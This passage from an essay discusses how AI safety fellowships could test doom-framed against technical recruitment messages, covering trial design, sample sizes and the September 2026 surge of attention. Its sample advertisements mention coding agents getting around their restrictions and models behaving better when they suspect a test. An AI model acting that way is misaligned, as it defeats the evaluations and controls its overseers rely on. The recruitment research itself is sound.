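A recruiter can combine the two framings, as *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* did in an earlier appeal to people outside the field. It warned that far fewer people were working on alignment than readers might think and that the existing research wasn't on track, but called alignment "a solvable problem, if we get our act together". It also addressed readers who had come to find the subject distasteful, and said its author had once felt much the same.

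For a job advertisement, a combined message might read like this invented example:

> Some of our researchers think there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause human extinction, while others think it much less likely. All of us think the risk is high enough to work on. In this job you would build monitors that detect when a coding agent tries to get around its restrictions. Two people do this now, and with a third we could test every new model before its release.

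The first three sentences answer the honesty objection, because applicants learn what their colleagues believe and that those colleagues disagree with one another. A sceptical engineer can also see that they would not have to profess a belief in doom. The rest describes a concrete task and what one more person would change. Someone who cares only about elegant problems can see that the team has a purpose, which might reduce the drift towards less important work.

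The closest thing to a test of this combination gives little reason for confidence. Johanna's mixed article, which moved from fear to hope, raised perceived risk by an amount between those for the fear and hope articles. Johanna reported significant increases in the intention to read and talk about AI risk only for the other two articles. Mixing fear and hope may dilute both feelings. But the hopeful part of the mixed article described what other people were doing about the risk, whereas a job advertisement offers the reader something to do.

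The opening sentence could still put off some applicants. Researchers told Gates and Burns that they disliked a focus on existential risk, and a few may stop reading at the word "extinction". The dial tests suggest starting with something that has already happened. An advertisement could open with a real case of an agent getting around its restrictions, explain why that would be much more dangerous in a more capable system, and then give the team's range of estimates. This order seems better for machine-learning researchers, since it starts with the evidence they have asked for. Students who have never heard the case for AI safety may need to know the stakes earlier to see why anyone would monitor a coding agent.

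## How to test a recruitment message

A fellowship unsure whether to open its recruitment email with the danger of AI or with the work could test both on its own mailing list. It would randomly assign people to receive different versions, measure everyone who applied, and follow the applicants for two years. No AI safety programme appears to have published a trial like this, but researchers in other fields have run most of its parts.

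### Choosing whom to email

*Attracting Talented and Prosocial Applicants* (Krenk, 2023) describes a registered trial that is a good model. A Ghanaian charity trains recent graduates to teach in remote secondary schools, and about 2,500 people had registered interest on its website without finishing an application. Krenk planned to send them reminder emails that stressed either the benefit to children and the community or the benefit to the fellow's career. Each email would also include a photograph of a male or female former fellow, making four groups of about 625. Krenk registered the main outcomes in advance: how many people applied, how well they did in selection, and how strongly they wanted to help others. The trial is still listed as in development and no results seem to have been published, so it is a guide to design only.

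AI safety fellowships could test messages on their lists of newsletter subscribers, course graduates and people who abandoned an application form. A computer should assign each person a version at random, and any reminder should use the same version. About a quarter of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before, and a new email probably changes little for them, so the trial should analyse them separately. This would be easier if MATS recorded which round each returning applicant had tried and how far they got, as its own analysts advised.

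A mailing list leaves out anyone whom earlier doom-framed messages had already put off the field. To reach some of them, a fellowship could also test its messages on machine-learning students who aren't on its list. Krenk planned a second sample of about 1,000 people recruited through social media, mainly to learn how the messages worked, and meant to concentrate on those who had never heard of the charity. Participants would only say how likely they were to apply. A fellowship could give the students a link to the real application form, since clicking and applying are better evidence than a stated intention.

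### Writing the three versions

The versions should differ in their opening and in nothing else. For a fellowship on testing AI models, they might begin like this:

| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
| Doom | AI systems may take control from humanity within a few years, and everyone could die. There is very little time to prevent this, and we need people now. |
| Technical | Some AI models behave better when they suspect a test. Our fellows look for ways to detect this, and many promising methods are still untried. |
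| Combined | AI systems may take control from humanity within a few years, and everyone could die. Some models already behave better when they suspect a test, and our fellows look for ways to detect this. |

After that, every email would give the same projects, dates, pay, entry requirements and number of places, in the same order. Pay would also need to be equally prominent in each email, because a stipend that stood out more in the technical version could hide any effect of the framing. Robinson, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the call*, sent each of 15,860 students at a university in Michigan one of five emails about a tutoring job. The email that stressed the pay nearly tripled applications compared with a generic one, while emails about helping children, building a career or meeting other students made no difference.

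The subject line should also be the same across versions. Krenk planned to focus on people who opened the email, which is safe only if the version doesn't affect who opens it. A fellowship that wants to test an alarming subject line has to compare everyone it emailed, including people who never opened the message.

The doom version combines a high estimate of the risk, vivid language and a call to hurry. If it puts engineers off, the trial won't show which of these was responsible. A fourth version could give a sober estimate without the vivid language or the call to hurry. A plain email with only the facts about the job would help show whether a gap between the doom and technical versions arises because one attracts strong people or because the other repels them. But every extra version needs hundreds more applicants, so most programmes would do better to start with two or three.

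A programme can honestly send the doom version only if its leaders believe it, so the trial would have to run at organisations whose leaders are already fairly worried. People on their mailing lists may also be more worried than average, which would limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

### What to record and when

| Time | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the email | Neuroticism, education, past research and code, and what the person has already seen about AI risk |
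| With the application | Neuroticism again, distress over the past two weeks, motives, willingness to change one's mind, and taste for urgency |
| During selection | A supervised work test |
| After 6, 12 and 24 months | Job, type of contract, research topic, supervisor's rating and distress |

Measuring people before the email matters because an alarming message may make them anxious for an hour. Someone who fills in a personality questionnaire just after reading it may score higher on neuroticism than they would have the day before, and researchers would mistake a passing mood for a difference in who applied. A short questionnaire when people join the mailing list, weeks earlier, avoids this and also provides data on those who never apply. If the technically strongest subscribers apply less often after the doom email than after the technical one, the programme has direct evidence of the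 loss that critics worry about most.

Motives are harder to measure. In the tutoring study, students mostly said they had applied for reasons that made no difference when Robinson and colleagues put them in an email. A programme could measure willingness to change one's mind by asking applicants for a forecast about AI, showing them a relevant new result, and asking again. It could measure the taste for urgency by asking how much applicants enjoy working to tight deadlines on tasks unrelated to AI, so that a high estimate of the risk isn't mistaken for a personality trait.

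The tutoring application put its questions about motives at the end, with a note that the answers would not affect hiring, to encourage candour. An AI safety programme should go further and withhold the personality and distress scores from everyone involved in selection.

The people who mark the work test shouldn't know which email an applicant received, and that information should also be withheld from any language model that helps with the scoring. Markers should see the test without the cover letter, because applicants tend to repeat an advertisement's language, and someone who read the doom email may write about catastrophe in the letter. The test must be supervised because many people now use AI to write applications. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a report based on 25 interviews with job seekers, employers and others in the field, describes applicants who couldn't discuss the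 experience on their own CVs.

All this makes a long form longer, but a programme can cut something else. The two parts of MATS's research-taste test, for example, overlapped so much that its analysts recommended dropping one.

After people apply, they should all receive the same full account of the job and of what the organisation's leaders think about the risk. As in the Zambian trial, this keeps the wording of the advertisement from affecting how people work later. It also means that everyone has the full account before accepting a place.

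The follow-up dates match the usual course of these careers. By six months, most fellows have finished a three-month programme, and by twelve many are working on an extension. By 24 months the extension funding has normally run out, so anyone still in the field has probably found another source of income. The trial should also follow rejected applicants, because some will enter AI safety work through another programme. Mentors' ratings are a readily available measure of fellows' performance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes ratings of skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. A trial should report these ratings separately, because doom framing might raise commitment while lowering skill, and an average would hide both changes.

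### How many applicants a trial needs

Researchers commonly design trials for 80% power at the 5% level. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a trait such as neuroticism, the number of applicants needed for each version is about

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the standardised difference. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of applicants. The last column below assumes that 5% of the people who receive an email apply.

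| Difference to detect | Applicants per version | Applicants for three versions | People to email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in a trait | 390 | 1,170 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 in a trait | 1,570 | 4,710 | 94,000 |
| Strong applicants rise from 10% to 13% | 1,770 | 5,310 | 106,000 |

These figures are for one comparison chosen in advance, such as whether applicants who received the doom email are more neurotic than those who received the technical one. To compare all three versions with each other while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, a programme needs about 520 applicants per version to detect a difference of 0.2. Imprecise measurement raises the number further. If half of the variation in work-test scores is noise, the trial needs twice as many applicants to detect the same difference in underlying skill.

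A loss of strong applicants is the hardest effect to detect because they are rare. If 5% of people apply and one in ten of those is strong, 1,000 emails bring in five strong applicants. To detect a one-third drop in that number, a programme would have to email about 23,000 people per version. It should still report the number of strong applicants alongside the share of applicants who are strong, because the share also falls when a message only attracts more weak applicants.

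Krenk's trial would probably have detected only fairly large differences in applicants' traits. With the two photographs combined, each message would go to about 1,250 people. If one in five applied, that would leave 250 applicants per message, enough to detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The registration leaves the field for the smallest detectable effect blank.

MATS is the fellowship best placed to run this test alone. If all 2,203 of its summer 2026 applicants had come through a randomised email, they would have formed three groups of about 730, enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in a trait. But many applicants hear about MATS from friends, courses and job boards. If only a third had come through the email, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.25 standard deviations.

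### Pooling several programmes

A small programme cannot run a useful trial alone. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, takes about 25 people at a time. If a programme of that size had 300 applicants, a trial of three versions of a message could detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in a trait, which is larger than even the critics' argument requires. Four such programmes together could detect a difference of 0.2. Detecting a rise in the share of strong applicants from 10% to 13% would take about 18 programmes, or six over three rounds.

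Each programme has to send every version of the message. If one sent only doom emails and another only technical ones, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the message from differences between the programmes. The analysts should calculate the difference between versions within each programme, then average those differences. This prevents bias if one programme's applicants are more anxious or more skilled overall than another's.

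People often subscribe to several lists, and the trial couldn't use anyone who received both a doom email and a technical one. The organisers can prevent this with a shared rule that picks the version from the email address, so that each person gets the same version from every programme and the programmes don't have to exchange their lists. The programmes also need to use the same questionnaire, work test and definition of "strong". This is easiest for programmes that recruit people at a similar stage. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by how much experience they expect, and puts SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA:AI and Pivotal in its middle group.

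Recommendations can also expose people to both versions of the message. ERA:AI, a research fellowship in Cambridge, asks readers of its announcement to encourage others, because "people are more likely to apply if you recommend they do". In a trial, someone who received the technical email may forward it to a friend who received the doom email. A personal link in each email would show who had passed it on, and anyone who came through a friend's link should stay in the group they were first assigned to. Because of privacy rules, Robinson and colleagues could count only applications made through the emailed link in the tutoring study. An AI safety trial should get applicants' permission to match their addresses to the mailing list, so that it also counts people who read the email and later found the form themselves.

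Programmes should repeat the trial even if the first result is striking. People Lab's *How do we attract talent to government jobs?* describes a trial with Govern for America, which places recent graduates in state and local government. In early results, people who received an advertisement headed "Change the system" were 50% more likely to apply than those who received "Challenge yourself", but in follow-up years the differences were no longer statistically significant. "Change the system" also attracted candidates with more negative views of public servants, which is a drawback in people who would be working with them. Counting only applications would not have revealed this.

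### How to misread the results

A programme that studies only the people it admits, because they are easier to reach than applicants, could miss a difference between the emails. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, or 40 for each of three versions of the email, so it could detect only a difference of 0.63 standard deviations or more. Interviewers may also have already turned away the most visibly anxious applicants, which would hide such a difference.

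Asking people already in the field what first drew them in is cheaper than a trial, but selective memory could make two similar groups look very different. In an invented example, 100 people enter after an alarming video and 100 after a technical talk, and 30 in each group are anxious. In the video group, 90% of the anxious people remember the video as their first contact, but only half of the calm people do. The rest name a talk they went to later. The survey would find that 44% of those who name the video are anxious, against 24% of those who name a talk.

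Earlier exposure to doom messages can hide their effect even in a randomised trial. After Coxon's post, very few people interested in AI can be reading about extinction for the first time, so an email tests the effect of one more doom message on people who have already seen many. Suppose the email shifts the mix of applicants by 0.2 among people new to the idea and has no effect on the rest. If half the applicants are new to it, the overall difference is only 0.1, and the trial needs four times as many applicants to detect it. Even if the trial found no effect, doom-framed videos might have shaped who joined the mailing list years before. To test that, programmes would have to randomise much earlier, for instance by having university groups at some campuses advertise an introductory course with a doom framing while groups at others use a technical one. Students on a campus share friends and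 lecturers, so such a trial would need many campuses.

A recruitment message can change who applies without changing how many apply. Frohnweiler (2024) tested a campaign in Ghana that aimed to strengthen young women's belief that they could succeed, among women who had registered for free training. The campaign had no effect on how many started the training, but it changed which women did, and those who started performed better and were more likely to finish. Some of the improvement may have come from the added confidence rather than from the change in who started. A doom message could similarly replace curious applicants with frightened ones, or the reverse, without changing the number of applications.

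Strain that develops after entry can also inflate the apparent effect of a message. Suppose the people who applied after the doom email start out 0.2 standard deviations more anxious than their peers, and a year of work adds another 0.3. Without the earlier measurements, a reader might attribute the whole 0.5 gap to the email.

### September 2026 as a natural experiment

After Coxon's resignation, a doom-framed post reached an enormous audience within days, but hardly any numbers are available for comparing programme applications before and after it. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September, just before the post. ERA:AI's deadline was 13 September, a few days after the post, but the fellowship doesn't seem to have published a count. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), many other winter programmes had closed by October, so many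 newly interested people may have had nowhere to apply.

The only figure that has appeared since is tiny. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reported in December on a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. Its organisers advertised it everywhere they could and expected high demand, but in two days they got five sign-ups, three of them spam. After several days of recruiting people directly, they had 30 participants and were turning good candidates away. This shows that public attention doesn't automatically fill a new programme, but a new course for founders, set up at a few days' notice, is weak evidence about fellowships in general.

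Larger numbers would still be hard to interpret, because so much else happened at the same time. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that events earlier in the year had already made the public receptive, including a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That result could have drawn mathematicians towards AI for reasons unrelated to doom.

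The routes into the field were changing too. On 3 September, 80,000 Hours launched an AI career adviser that anyone can use without applying (Addison, Luca and Cheng, *AI Uplift for Careers*, 2026). MATS had moved to three cohorts a year, so its next round won't be directly comparable with the same season a year earlier. New fellowships opened in the autumn, and in October the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three campaigns to get creators and musicians talking about AI safety.

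Interest was also rising before the post. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which appeared before Coxon resigned, reports hundreds of applications for individual jobs, including 670 for one. Its interviewees attribute this to growing public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, nonprofits and technology companies. AI-written applications also increased the total. Any count from late 2026 would probably have been higher than the year before even if Coxon had kept his job.

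Comparing applications with those in another field could rule out some other explanations for a rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applications to AI safety fellowships rise from 1,000 to 1,600 while applications to similar fellowships in biosecurity rise by 40%. Without the surge, AI safety applications might also have risen by 40%, to 1,400, which leaves 200 extra applications to explain. Coxon's post, the chief executives, GPT-6 Astra or the new campaigns could have prompted them, and we couldn't tell from the count whether the extra applicants were anxious, curious or good at research.

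ERA:AI may be able to make a first check from its own records. Applications usually bunch up before a deadline, so it would compare the share that arrived in the last few days with that share in earlier rounds. An unusual jump would suggest that the week's news had brought people in, and their selection scores would give some idea of how they compared with earlier applicants.
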